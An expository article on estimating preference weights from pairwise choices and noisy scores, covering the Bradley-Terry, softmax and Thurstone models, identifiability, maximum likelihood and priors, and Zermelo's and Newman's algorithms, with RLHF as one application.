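# Estimating preference parameters from choices and noisy numerical rewards

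## What is being estimated, and from what data

Preference estimation is the statistical problem of inferring how much a person values each of a set of options. These values can't be observed directly, so they have to be estimated from behaviour that depends on them but is partly random, such as which of two options the person picks or what score they give to one. Psychologists, transport planners and chess federations have all faced versions of this problem. Developers of AI language models now face it too, because they train their models partly on human judgments of the models' answers.

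The usual approach describes each option by a list of numbers, its features. For an answer to a question, the features might be one number for how accurate it is and another for how brief it is. The person's tastes are a matching list, θ (theta), with one weight per feature. These weights are the preference parameters. The worth of an option with features a is the inner product of the two lists, which means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results:

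worth of a = ⟨a, θ⟩ = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + …

Suppose someone puts a weight of 2 on accuracy and 0.5 on brevity. An answer with features (1, 3) is worth 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5 to that person, and an answer with features (2, 0) is worth 4. The learner, the person or program doing the estimating, observes the features and estimates the weights, θ. It can then use θ to value options that nobody has judged yet, which is the main reason to estimate weights rather than the worth of each option separately.

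Real features are rarely so easy to interpret. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes the features of a question and its answer from the internal state of a language model, which is a list of 768 numbers for the smallest version of GPT-2 and 12,288 for GPT-3. A weighted sum of so many features can express much more than the accuracy-and-brevity example suggests, but the individual weights no longer mean anything to a human reader. In the simplest case, each option has its own feature, equal to 1 for that option and 0 for all the others, and θ is the list of worths.

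### Choices and scores

A comparison is a record of which of two options a person chose. In one example from PRISM, a dataset of human judgments on language-model answers, someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a more recent source. The learner sees only which answer the rater preferred, not how much better it seemed.

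People are not fully consistent in such judgments, so a model of them has to give probabilities. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A over B) = exp(β × worth of A) / [exp(β × worth of A) + exp(β × worth of B)]

The softmax likelihood extends the same rule to any number of options. The inverse temperature β sets how sharply choices follow differences in worth. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β goes to infinity the person always takes the best option.

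A numerical reward is a score for a single option, equal to the option's worth plus random noise:

R = ⟨a, θ⟩ + η, where η is normal with mean 0 and variance σ²

Someone who values an answer at 3.5 might score it 4.1 on one occasion and 3.2 on another, and σ measures how widely such scores vary.

Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2024) say in *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* that comparisons are less noisy than scores and easier to combine across raters, but that scores generally carry more information. Comparisons may be easier to combine because a generous marker and a stingy one can agree about which answer is better even when they give it very different scores. Scores may carry more information because a comparison depends only on the difference between two options' worths. Adding 5 to the worth of every option raises every expected score by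 5 but changes no choice probability. The paper does not test its premise that comparisons are less noisy, since all its experiments use synthetic data.

### Origins

The study of comparisons began in psychology. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Louis Thurstone noted that a person who judges the same two handwriting specimens several times will not always prefer the same one. He defined his scale so that a specimen's perceived excellence is normally distributed around its usual value, and he inferred the distance between two specimens from the share of judgments that favored each. Soon afterwards, in a paper dated to either 1928 or 1929, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo wrote down what is now called the Bradley-Terry formula. He wanted to rate chess players who had not all met equally often, so he looked for the playing strengths that made the tournament results most probable. According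 to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, the field then saw little work for about 25 years, and the researchers who revived it did not cite Zermelo and may not have known of him. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered the model in 1952. In 1959 Duncan Luce derived the version for any number of options from an axiom about choice, one of many derivations collected in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023). In *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972), the economist Daniel McFadden made the idea a practical tool for predicting choices from the attributes of the options, such as the cost and waiting time of a bus journey. His team forecast that BART, the San Francisco area's new rail system, would carry 6.3 percent of work trips. The official forecast was about 15 percent, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2 percent.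 McFadden later wrote in Access Magazine that the team had been, to some extent, "right for the wrong reasons", because it had overestimated both people's willingness to walk to public transport and their use of buses once BART was running. Machine-learning researchers adopted the same formula when they began to train language models on human comparisons, and Liu and colleagues single out OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in 2022, as the landmark.

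### Stored comparisons, then new scores

Comparisons and scores often come from different people at different times. A company that develops a language model may already have a large dataset of comparisons, collected in batches from many raters. Later it wants to adapt the model to one user, who scores each answer as it arrives. Agnihotri and colleagues study this setting. Their simulations start with a dataset of 20 comparisons and use 10 possible answers with 4 features each. The user then gives 100 scores, one per round.

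The file of comparisons is offline data because it is complete before learning starts, and the learner has no influence over which pairs the raters saw. The user's scores are online data because the learner picks each answer and can use the earlier scores to do so. This lets it try options it is still unsure about, but some of the answers it gives the user will be poor. Collecting judgments this way from human raters is also expensive, and Agnihotri and colleagues note that developers therefore often replace the raters with a reward model, a neural network fitted to earlier comparisons.

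The raters who made the stored comparisons may have different tastes from the user. Agnihotri and colleagues therefore give the rater separate parameters ϑ, drawn from a normal distribution centred on the user's true θ with variance 1/λ² in each coordinate. They call λ the rater's knowledgeability. When λ is large, the rater's tastes almost coincide with the user's, and when it is small, the stored comparisons are a poor guide to what the user wants. λ is separate from β, so a rater with a high β and a low λ chooses very consistently but often differently from how the user would, and collecting more comparisons from that rater will not help much.

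Treating a group of raters as one person with one ϑ is a considerable simplification. Thurstone faced this problem in 1927, when he moved from many judgments by one observer to single judgments by many observers. He thought it safe for practical purposes to treat the group as following one normal curve, provided that it was "not split in some curious way" by prejudices for or against particular elements. People who judge AI answers on politics, or on how blunt an answer should be, may well be split in that way. The method of Agnihotri and colleagues extends to several raters, each with their own β and λ, but someone has to supply or estimate those values.

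### An example with two answers

A very small case is enough to show how the estimation works. Take one question and two answers, A and B, and let d be the worth of A minus the worth of B. The learner does not know d. It has the following to go on:

- Raters compared A with B 10 times and chose A in 8 of them.
- The user scored each answer 4 times, with noise of σ = 1, and A's mean score came out 0.5 higher than B's.
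- Before any of this, the learner's uncertainty about each worth was a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/2, independently for the two answers. Variances add when one takes the difference of independent quantities, so d started with mean 0 and variance 1.

For simplicity, we assume that β = 1 and that the raters share the user's tastes exactly, so the same d underlies both the choices and the scores. The Bradley-Terry formula then reduces to P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

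Both sets of data favour A. But 8 out of 10 is a proportion and 0.5 is a difference in marks, so averaging them directly makes no sense, and it is not obvious which should count for more. The probability of each result under a given value of d puts them on a common scale.

### Likelihood, prior and posterior

That probability, as a function of the unknown parameter, is the likelihood:

likelihood of θ = P(data | θ)

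The bar means "given". Scores are continuous, so we use the height of the normal curve at the observed score in place of a probability. The models above assume that the observations are independent once θ is fixed, so the likelihood of the whole dataset is the product of the likelihoods of the individual observations, including both comparisons and scores.

In the example, if d = 0, every comparison is a coin toss, and any particular sequence of eight choices of A and two of B has probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.001. If d = 1, a rater chooses A with probability 0.73, and the same sequence has probability 0.73⁸ × 0.27², or about 0.006. The likelihood of d = 1 is therefore about six times that of d = 0. This doesn't mean that d = 1 is six times as probable as d = 0, because that also depends on how plausible each value was before the choices were observed.

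The maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE, is the parameter value under which the observed data are most probable:

MLE = the θ that maximises P(data | θ)

This is what Zermelo computed for his chess players.

The prior is a probability distribution over the parameter that expresses what the learner assumes before it sees the data. For d in the example it is the normal curve with mean 0 and variance 1:

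prior of d ∝ exp(−d²/2)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". This curve is about 0.61 times as high at d = 1 as at d = 0, so the prior leans mildly towards the two answers being equally good.

The posterior is the distribution over the parameter after the data are in. Bayes' rule gives it as the product of likelihood and prior, up to a constant that makes the total probability equal to 1:

P(θ | data) ∝ P(data | θ) × P(θ)

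With only the comparisons as data, the posterior is about 6 × 0.61, or 3.7, times as high at d = 1 as at d = 0. Including the user's eight scores would multiply that ratio by another factor of the same kind.

The maximum a posteriori estimate, or MAP estimate, is the parameter value at which the posterior is highest:

MAP estimate = the θ that maximises P(data | θ) × P(θ)

If the prior is flat, the MAP estimate and the MLE are the same. The MAP estimate is a single value, so it leaves out how wide the posterior is around its peak. That width matters a good deal when a learner still has to decide what to try next.

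The learner uses a prior partly because maximum likelihood can break down on small datasets. If the raters had chosen A in all ten comparisons, every increase in d would have made those choices more probable, and the comparisons alone would have had no finite MLE. Glickman points out that the same thing happens to a chess player who has won or lost every game, and that a Bayesian analysis avoids it because the results revise the prior into a posterior. The drawback is that someone has to choose the prior, and with only ten comparisons and eight scores, the estimate depends noticeably on that choice. If the learner had started with a variance of 10 for d instead of the example's 1, it would have reached a larger estimate from the same data.

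## The softmax model of choice

The softmax formula follows from a simple account of how a person chooses. On each occasion the person forms an impression of every option, equal to the option's worth plus a random error, and takes the option with the best impression. With u_i for the worth of option i and ε_i for the error:

impression of i = u_i + ε_i

The worths stay the same from one occasion to the next and the errors do not, so the same person can pick A on Monday and B on Tuesday. Economists call this a random utility model. The choice probabilities depend on the distribution of the errors. They take the softmax form if the errors are independent and all have the same Gumbel distribution:

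P(ε_i ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−βx))

The Gumbel distribution looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The inverse temperature β sets its width. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* gives the variance as π²/(6β²), so the standard deviation is about 1.28 at β = 1 and half that at β = 2. The mean is slightly above zero, but it is the same for every option, so it doesn't affect which impression is largest.

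The errors can represent several kinds of variation. Thurstone modeled one observer whose impressions fluctuate. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, points out that this is formally equivalent to drawing people at random from a population, each with fixed tastes, and letting each choose once. So if ten raters in a dataset of human judgments each see a pair once and seven prefer A, the result alone does not show whether the raters are inconsistent or disagree with each other.

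### From Gumbel noise to softmax

The quickest derivation treats the choice as a race. Yellott (1977) uses it in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* to prove a result he credits to Holman and Marley.

1. Convert each impression into a time, T_i = exp(−β × impression of i). A better impression gives a shorter time, so the person's choice is the option with the shortest time.

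2. Work out how these times vary. Substituting into the Gumbel formula gives P(T_i > t) = exp(−v_i t), where v_i = exp(βu_i). This is the same law that governs the decay of a radioactive atom, and v_i is the rate. Options with higher worth have higher rates and tend to finish sooner.

3. Find the probability that option i finishes first. The chance that it finishes in a short interval dt around time t is v_i exp(−v_i t) dt, and the chance that another option j is still running at that point is exp(−v_j t). Multiplying these together and adding up over all times gives

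P(i) = ∫ v_i exp(−(v_1 + … + v_K) t) dt = v_i / (v_1 + … + v_K)

Putting exp(βu_i) back in place of v_i gives the softmax:

P(i) = exp(βu_i) / [exp(βu_1) + … + exp(βu_K)]

With only two options, A and B, we can divide the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(βu_A). What remains depends only on the difference in worth, d = u_A − u_B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βd))

The probability of choosing A over B is the logistic function of βd. The odds of choosing A over B are exp(βd), so each extra unit of βd multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

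### Thurstone's normal noise

Thurstone's model has the same structure with normal errors instead of Gumbel ones. In its simplest version, which he called Case V, the errors have the same standard deviation s for every option. If they are also independent, the difference between two errors is normal with standard deviation s√2, and

P(A over B) = Φ(d / (s√2))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The two models are hard to tell apart on pairs. The table gives the probability of choosing A when β = 1 and both kinds of error have a standard deviation of 1.28.

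| Worth of A minus worth of B | Gumbel noise (softmax) | Normal noise (Thurstone) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.709 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.865 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.951 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.997 |

Luce published a table showing the same thing in 1959. Yellott adds that a large body of comparisons reported by Dawkins in 1969 fits both models very well, along with a third model that Dawkins had proposed. The softmax and normal models' predictions differ noticeably only when one option is far better. At a difference of 8, the softmax model gives the worse option about one chance in 3,000, and the normal model gives it about one in 200,000. A single careless click on a terrible answer is therefore much stronger evidence against a large difference under normal noise than under Gumbel noise.

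Pairwise comparisons can't establish that the noise is Gumbel, because Yellott showed that other distributions, though unappealing ones, produce exactly the same logistic probabilities for pairs. Once people also choose among three options, Gumbel noise is the only independent, identically distributed noise that reproduces the softmax. Yellott conjectured that choices among three options would determine the type of noise in general. He later reported a counterexample, but his result about the Gumbel distribution stands.

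Convenience is a major reason researchers use the softmax rather than the normal model. The softmax has a closed formula for any number of options, while the normal model has none for more than two. McFadden wrote in 1976 that a general version of the normal model, in which tastes vary across people, required too much computation to be practical to fit by standard methods with more than four options. Faster computers and simulation have since greatly reduced this problem.

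### Choosing among several options, and ranking them

The derivation does not depend on there being only two options, so the same formula covers a choice from K options. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026) use the K-option form to learn a person's taste in images by having them pick a favourite from each set.

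Suppose we add a third answer, C, to A and B, and the worths are 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C, with β = 1. The exponentials are 2.718, 1 and 0.368, which add up to 4.086. The person therefore picks A with probability 2.718 / 4.086 = 0.665, B with probability 0.245 and C with probability 0.090.

A full ranking carries more information than a single choice. The Plackett-Luce model treats it as a series of choices: the person picks the best of all the options, then the best of those that remain, and so on. The probability of the ranking is the product of the softmax probabilities at each step. For A first, B second and C third:

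P(A, B, C) = 0.665 × [1 / (1 + 0.368)] = 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486

The same calculation covers all six possible rankings.

| Ranking, best to worst | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.486 |
| B, A, C | 0.216 |
| A, C, B | 0.179 |
| C, A, B | 0.066 |
| B, C, A | 0.029 |
| C, B, A | 0.024 |

A person who forms one impression of each option and sorts the impressions will produce exactly these probabilities without choosing in stages. In the race above, the finishing times are memoryless, so once the winner has finished, the others continue as if they had just started. The three rankings that put A ahead of B have a total probability of 0.731, the same as when A and B are the only options.

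The probability of a ranking does depend on whether the person picks the best answer first or eliminates the worst first. If they eliminate the worst first, using the same rule with the signs of the worths reversed, the ranking A, C, B has probability 0.216 rather than 0.179. The Plackett-Luce model is therefore slightly wrong for rankings collected by elimination.

Another common shortcut is to break a ranking into pairs and treat each pair as a separate comparison. A ranking of three options yields three pairs, and a ranking of five yields ten. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, note that this keeps the data but loses their joint structure. In the three-answer example, three independent comparisons would form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, with probability 0.127, but a ranking can never contain a cycle. Katkuri and colleagues tested both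 the full Plackett-Luce model and the pairwise shortcut on simulated robot-arm tasks, with an AI model ranking three, four or five camera images at a time. On every task, the full model matched or beat the other methods for at least one ranking size. This is modest evidence for the full model, since it had three attempts at each task and the purely pairwise methods had one. The version that broke the same rankings into pairs was also competitive.

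### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Under the softmax, the ratio of two options' probabilities depends only on those two options:

P(i) / P(j) = exp(β(u_i − u_j))

The other options affect only the denominator, which cancels in the ratio of two choice probabilities. In the example, A is 2.7 times as likely as B whether or not C is available. This property, called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, is essentially the axiom Luce started from.

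*Discrete Choice Modeling* (Betancourt, 2026) explains that this property lets an analyst calculate choice probabilities for any subset of options from those for the full set, which makes it easier to combine data from people who saw different menus. The property also makes it easy to forecast choices when a new product is introduced, because the analyst can use θ and the product's features to add one more term to the denominator.

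The standard counterexample involves buses. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a blue bus, and the operator adds a red bus that is identical except for its colour. If commuters don't care about colour, half should still drive and a quarter should take each bus. The softmax keeps the car and the blue bus at equal odds and gives the red bus the same odds, so it predicts one third for each. This means a third of the drivers would switch to a bus just because a second colour was available. With ten colours of bus, the softmax predicts that only one commuter in eleven would still drive. Betancourt notes that some shift away from driving would make sense if the extra bus cut waiting times or added seats, but here it does neither.

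McFadden makes the same point with two bicycles and a pony, and credits the underlying objection to the economist Gerard Debreu, who raised it in 1960. He also shows that switching to independent normal errors does not help. If three options have equal worths and their errors are drawn independently from any shared distribution, each option must by symmetry be chosen one third of the time. The problem comes from assuming that the errors are independent. A commuter in the mood for a bus today will have a good impression of both buses, and if the two impressions always rise and fall together, the second bus can only take passengers from the first.

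More flexible models therefore allow the errors of similar options to be correlated. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called the independence property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and proposed correlated normal errors. McFadden, in *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location*, kept the softmax but applied it to groups of similar alternatives. With these models, the analyst also has to estimate the correlations or decide which options belong together.

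Adding duplicates should also sometimes leave the odds unchanged. Yellott compares a choice between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk with a choice between k identical copies of each. The probability of choosing coffee should be the same in both. Under the softmax it is, because the copies multiply every drink's total by k. Yellott proved that Gumbel noise is the only independent, identically distributed noise that preserves these probabilities for any worths. With normal noise, adding copies of every drink would gradually favour the most popular one. The softmax therefore handles duplicates badly only when some options have more of them than others.

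Choices between AI answers can easily fall into the second group. Suppose raters pick the best of five equally good answers, four of which are close paraphrases of each other. If they treat the four as one answer, they will pick the fifth half the time and each paraphrase an eighth of the time. A learner that fits the softmax with β = 1 to those choices will wrongly estimate the fifth answer's value to be ln 4, or about 1.4, higher than that of each paraphrase.

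Asking about only two answers at a time avoids that error but keeps the assumption behind it. The softmax still implies that odds multiply along a chain. If the odds of A over B are 2.7 and those of B over C are 2.7, the odds of A over C must be about 7.4. Near-duplicates can break this rule too. Suppose raters split evenly between A and B, and a copy of A with one typo corrected beats the original 95 percent of the time. The model then predicts that the corrected copy will also beat B 95 percent of the time, but raters would probably remain almost evenly split. How often people depart from the model in practice is an empirical question.

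### What choices cannot reveal

Even if people follow the softmax exactly, two things about their preferences are not identifiable, meaning that the learner cannot determine them from any amount of choice data.

Choices cannot determine the overall level of the worths. Adding a constant c to every worth multiplies every exponential by exp(βc), which cancels, so the choice probabilities stay the same. *The BCHOICE Procedure*, a SAS manual for statistical software, calls this a location shift. A comparison therefore cannot show whether the rater thought both answers were excellent or both were useless. Similarly, a random mood that raises or lowers every impression equally never changes which option ranks highest.

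When worth depends on features, the choice between options with features a and a′ depends only on ⟨a − a′, θ⟩, so any feature that is the same for both options drops out. If the raters only compare answers of equal length, their choices contain no information about the weight they put on brevity, and the learner can only guess the worth of a much shorter answer.

The scale of the worths is the other. β and θ enter the formula only as a product, so doubling every weight and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Each of these people chooses A over B 88 percent of the time:

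- Someone for whom A is worth 1 more than B, with β = 2.
- Someone for whom A is worth 2 more, with β = 1.
- Someone for whom A is worth 4 more, with β = 0.5.

The first has a mild preference and follows it consistently, while the last has a strong preference and follows it erratically. They cannot be told apart from choices alone. Larger menus or full rankings would not help, because every term contains the same product of preference strength and consistency.

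Analysts deal with both problems by convention. They fix the level by requiring the worths to sum to zero or by setting one option's worth to zero. They usually fix the scale by setting β = 1, as Bierlaire recommends in the lecture slides *Logit with multiple alternatives*. In the example with only A and B, the sum-to-zero rule gives A a worth of d/2 and B a worth of −d/2. With β = 1, one unit of worth is the difference at which a person picks the better of two options 73 percent of the time.

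Within one person's data, these conventions do not affect the predicted choices, the order of the options or the ratio between two weights. If accuracy counts four times as much as brevity, it does so at any β. Transport economists rely on this when they estimate the monetary value of travel time. They divide the weight on time by the weight on cost, and β cancels.

Worths from different datasets or different people may not be comparable, because each set of worths can have its own zero point. Suppose one dataset contains only good answers and another only bad ones, and an analyst centres the worths in each at zero. An answer with a worth of 1 in the bad set may then be worse than an answer with a worth of −1 in the good set. The usual remedy is to include some of the same answers in both sets, or to have raters compare answers across the sets, so that all the worths share one zero point.

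Differences in β between people are harder to correct for. Suppose rater 1 prefers A to B with probability 0.88, and rater 2 prefers B to A with probability 0.73. With β = 1 for both, the fitted differences in worth (A minus B) are +2 and −1, and their average favours A. But if rater 1 really has β = 2 and rater 2 has β = 0.5, the true differences are +1 and −2, and the average favours B. Setting β = 1 for everyone treats rater 1's consistency as strength of preference. Both sets of values fit the choices equally well, so a developer that averages fitted worths over many users is implicitly judging how much weight to give each user.

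If two raters have the same θ, their choices determine the ratio of their βs, because any difference in how consistently they choose must come from β. The overall scale remains unknown, but numerical rewards can supply it because scores have units, provided that different people use those units in the same way.

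## Estimating parameters from choices alone

Once the level and scale of the worths are fixed by convention, the learner finds the θ that makes the recorded choices most probable.

### The likelihood and its slope

The likelihood of a large dataset is a product of many probabilities, and it soon becomes too small for a computer to store. Analysts therefore minimise the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which turns the product into a sum. For each comparison, let x be the features of the first option minus those of the second. Let y be 1 if the person chose the first option and 0 otherwise, and let p be the model's probability for the first option. Then

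NLL(θ) = −Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)], with p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β⟨x, θ⟩))

Liu and colleagues point out that this is a logistic regression on feature differences, so standard statistical software can fit it. The analyst has to omit the constant term that such software usually adds, because it would represent a habit of choosing whichever option came first.

The gradient, which gives the slope of the NLL for each weight, is

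gradient = −β Σ (y − p) x

Each comparison contributes the observed choice minus its predicted probability, multiplied by the difference in features. If people choose the more accurate answer more often than the model predicts, a gradient descent step increases the weight on accuracy. At the minimum, the contributions sum to zero. When every option has its own worth parameter, each option's expected number of wins under the fitted model therefore equals its actual number.

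Chess federations that use the Elo rating system apply the same gradient one game at a time. The winner's rating rises by a fixed step size multiplied by (1 − p), where p is the winner's chance of winning as predicted from the ratings, and the loser's rating falls by the same amount. A favourite with a 0.9 chance gains 0.1 of a step for winning, while an underdog who beats that favourite gains 0.9. The slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* describe this as stochastic gradient ascent on the Bradley-Terry likelihood. The ratings converge to the MLE if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. With a fixed step they keep fluctuating, but they can follow a player whose strength changes.

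### Why there is only one valley

The Hessian collects the second derivatives, which describe how the slope itself changes:

Hessian = β² Σ p(1 − p) x xᵀ

Here the outer product x xᵀ is the table of all products of two entries of x. The curvature of the NLL along any direction v is β² Σ p(1 − p) ⟨x, v⟩². Every term is a square multiplied by a positive number, so the curvature is never negative and the NLL is convex. A search that reaches a point with zero slope has therefore found the global minimum.

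Convexity does not guarantee that such a point exists or is unique. If ⟨x, v⟩ = 0 for every comparison, the NLL is constant along v, which is one of the unidentifiable directions from the previous section.

Choices from larger menus work the same way. The gradient contains the chosen option's features minus the menu's average features, with each option weighted by its predicted probability. The Hessian contains the covariance of the features under those probabilities, which also can't produce negative curvature.

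The Hessian also measures precision. It does not depend on y, so for this model it equals the Fisher information, and its inverse approximates the variance of the MLE. In the running example, raters chose A over B in 8 of 10 comparisons and β = 1. The gradient is −(8 − 10p), which is zero at p = 0.8, so

MLE of d = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 = 1.39

The information is 10 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.6, so the standard error is 1/√1.6, or about 0.79. A rough 95 percent interval for d runs from −0.16 to 2.94. The interval includes zero, so the ten comparisons do not quite rule out that the answers are equally good. A fair coin flipped ten times would give eight or more heads in about one of every 18 attempts.

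### Newton's method

In most problems the equation "gradient = 0" has no closed-form solution, so the learner has to approach it in steps. Newton's method divides the slope by the curvature to decide how far to go:

θ ← θ − Hessian⁻¹ × gradient

In the example, at d = 0, p is 0.5, the slope is −3 and the curvature is 2.5, so the first step moves d to 1.2. The next two steps give 1.377 and 1.386, and 1.386 is correct to three decimals.

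This method can fail if the starting point is bad. At d = 5 the curvature is only 0.066, so the first step overshoots to about −24. The curvature there is almost zero, which makes the next step enormous. Careful implementations shorten any step that fails to reduce the NLL.

The other drawback of Newton's method is the amount of computation it needs. With N parameters, each step solves a system of N equations, and the work grows as N³. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, writes that the method is typically the fastest choice for small problems but impractical for large ones.

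### Zermelo's update and a faster one

When each option has its own worth, there are simpler methods that avoid solving a system of equations. Let π_i = exp(u_i) be the strength of option i, with β = 1, and let w_ij be the number of times i beat j. Zermelo's algorithm from the 1920s repeats the update

π_i ← (total wins of i) / Σ_j [(w_ij + w_ji) / (π_i + π_j)]

A general technique called minorise-maximise (MM) also produces Zermelo's update. It replaces the log-likelihood with a simpler function that touches it at the current estimate and lies below it everywhere else, so maximising the simpler function never lowers the log-likelihood. Terms of the form −ln(π_i + π_j) are awkward because they tie two strengths together. As a function of the sum, −ln curves upwards, so its tangent lies below it. Replacing each of these terms with its tangent leaves a function in which every strength appears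 separately, and setting its derivative to zero gives Zermelo's update. Newman credits the statistician David Hunter's 2004 paper with the equivalence. Because the updates are the same, MM in this form is no faster than Zermelo's method.

Newman groups the terms of the same equation differently and gets

π_i ← Σ_j [w_ij π_j / (π_i + π_j)] / Σ_j [w_ji / (π_i + π_j)]

He proves that this converges to the same result from any starting point if a maximum exists and the strengths are updated one at a time, each using the latest values of the others. The two-answer example shows why updating one at a time matters. The correct ratio of A's strength to B's is 4, and both strengths start at 1.

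| Update rule | Ratio after pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zermelo, one at a time | 3.08 | 3.83 | 3.97 |
| Zermelo, both at once | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Newman, one at a time | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Newman, both at once | 16 | 1 | 16 |

With simultaneous updates, Zermelo's rule reaches the answer immediately only because there are just two options, and Newman's rule never reaches it. Han, Lu and Xu (2026), in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*, show that this kind of failure can also occur in larger problems. They attribute the speed of Newman's method more to one-at-a-time updating than to the formula. They prove that his formula is the fastest of its family only for a special class of comparison graphs, so the general explanation is still incomplete.

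Newman's rule still needs far fewer passes than Zermelo's in practice. On simulated tournaments with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, Newman's rule needed 12 passes on average and Zermelo's needed 1,270. On about 250,000 judgments of which of two photographed people looked older, Newman's needed 22 and Zermelo's needed 911. The smallest gain, on American football plays, was a factor of 3.4. *Efficient inference of rankings from multi-body comparisons* (2025) reports gains of roughly 5 to 400 times for a similar rule that handles contests among more than two competitors.

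These updates don't apply directly when worth is a weighted sum of features, because the weights are shared between options. Learners then use Newton's method if there are few features and gradient steps if there are many.

### When there is no best estimate

If the raters choose A in all ten comparisons, d has no finite MLE. This happens about 11 percent of the time when the true probability of choosing A is 0.8.

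The problem can arise even when no option wins or loses every comparison. Suppose raters disagreed about A and B, and about C and D, and the only other comparisons were between A and C, which A always won. Every answer then has at least one win and one loss. But raising the worths of A and B together makes A's wins over C more likely without changing the probabilities within each pair, so the NLL keeps falling as the gap between the pairs grows without limit, and no best estimate exists. If nobody had compared answers across the two pairs, raising A and B together would leave the NLL unchanged, and there would be infinitely many best estimates.

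L. R. Ford showed in 1957 that a finite and unique MLE exists if and only if the results are strongly connected. This means that if an arrow is drawn from each option to every option it has beaten at least once, one can follow arrows from any option to any other. Comparisons that link all the options are not enough, because however the options are split into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) shows that the condition is the same whichever of the usual conventions fixes the level of the worths. Strong connectivity is easy to check, but only after the results are in, so *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) looks for conditions on the true worths and the choice of pairs that make it likely.

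When the model scores options by their features, the corresponding problem is called separation. It occurs if some weighting of the features scores the chosen option at least as high as the rejected one in every comparison, and strictly higher in at least one. For example, if raters always pick the more accurate answer, the fitted weight on accuracy is infinite. Butler and Whelan, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, connect the two conditions by treating the Bradley-Terry model as a special case of logistic regression, for which statisticians already knew when estimates exist.

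Separation is almost unavoidable when there are more features than comparisons. If the feature differences are linearly independent, there are always weights that put the chosen option ahead by exactly 1 in every comparison. A learner with the 768 features of the smallest GPT-2 and 500 comparisons would normally face separation, however inconsistent the raters were.

Software does not always warn the user when the estimate diverges. With ten wins out of ten, each Newton step adds 1/p to d, so the estimate goes from 0 to 2 to 3.1 and then rises by slightly more than 1 per step. *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2020) notes that gradient descent without a penalty also diverges to infinity. A program that stops after a fixed number of steps, or when the slope is small enough, still prints a finite number, which depends on the stopping rule.

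One remedy is to delete options until the rest are strongly connected. Newman removed three of 66 vervet monkeys from a record of aggressive encounters for this reason. Deleting options may be harmless in a test of algorithms, but it is a poor way to find the best answer, because it would delete an answer that won every comparison.

### A prior as a penalty

A prior solves the problem without discarding data. Suppose the weights have independent normal priors with mean 0 and variance τ². Minus the logarithm of that prior is ‖θ‖²/(2τ²) plus a constant, where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights, so the MAP estimate minimises

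NLL(θ) + ‖θ‖² / (2τ²)

The second term is an L2 penalty, which machine-learning engineers often add simply to keep weights small. The penalty grows without limit in every direction and the NLL is never below zero, so their sum always has a minimum. The penalty also adds 1/τ² to the curvature in every direction, which makes the minimum unique. The estimate stays at the prior mean of zero along any direction about which the comparisons carry no information, and more comparisons of the same kind will not move it.

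In the running example, d has a prior variance of 1. With 8 wins out of 10, the MAP estimate solves

8 − 10p − d = 0

which gives d = 0.90, compared with the MLE of 1.39. The curvature there is 3.06, so the posterior has a standard deviation of roughly 0.57. With 10 wins out of 10 the equation is 10 − 10p − d = 0, and the estimate is 1.63 instead of infinity. The prior also settles the level of the two worths, because for any given d the penalty is smallest when they sum to zero.

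The estimates depend on the prior. Newman prefers a uniform prior on each option's probability of beating an average opponent, which puts a logistic distribution on each worth. This has the same effect as adding one fictitious win and one fictitious loss against an average opponent for each option. The enlarged dataset is always strongly connected, and the usual algorithms work on it unchanged. The table gives the resulting estimates of d in the example.

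| Prior | 8 wins in 10 | 10 wins in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None (MLE) | 1.39 | infinite |
| Normal on d, variance 10 | 1.31 | 3.36 |
| Logistic on each worth | 1.21 | 2.76 |
| Normal on d, variance 1 | 0.90 | 1.63 |

When the raters disagree, the two weaker priors barely change the estimate. When they are unanimous, the data show only that d is probably not small, and the prior largely determines how large the estimate is. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, who work mainly on image quality, warn in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) that unanimous answers do not allow a reliable estimate of a difference. They introduce a prior to reduce the error when there are few observers. With more data, an analyst can choose the strength of the penalty by cross-validation, fitting the model with each setting on some of the comparisons and checking how well it predicts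 the others.

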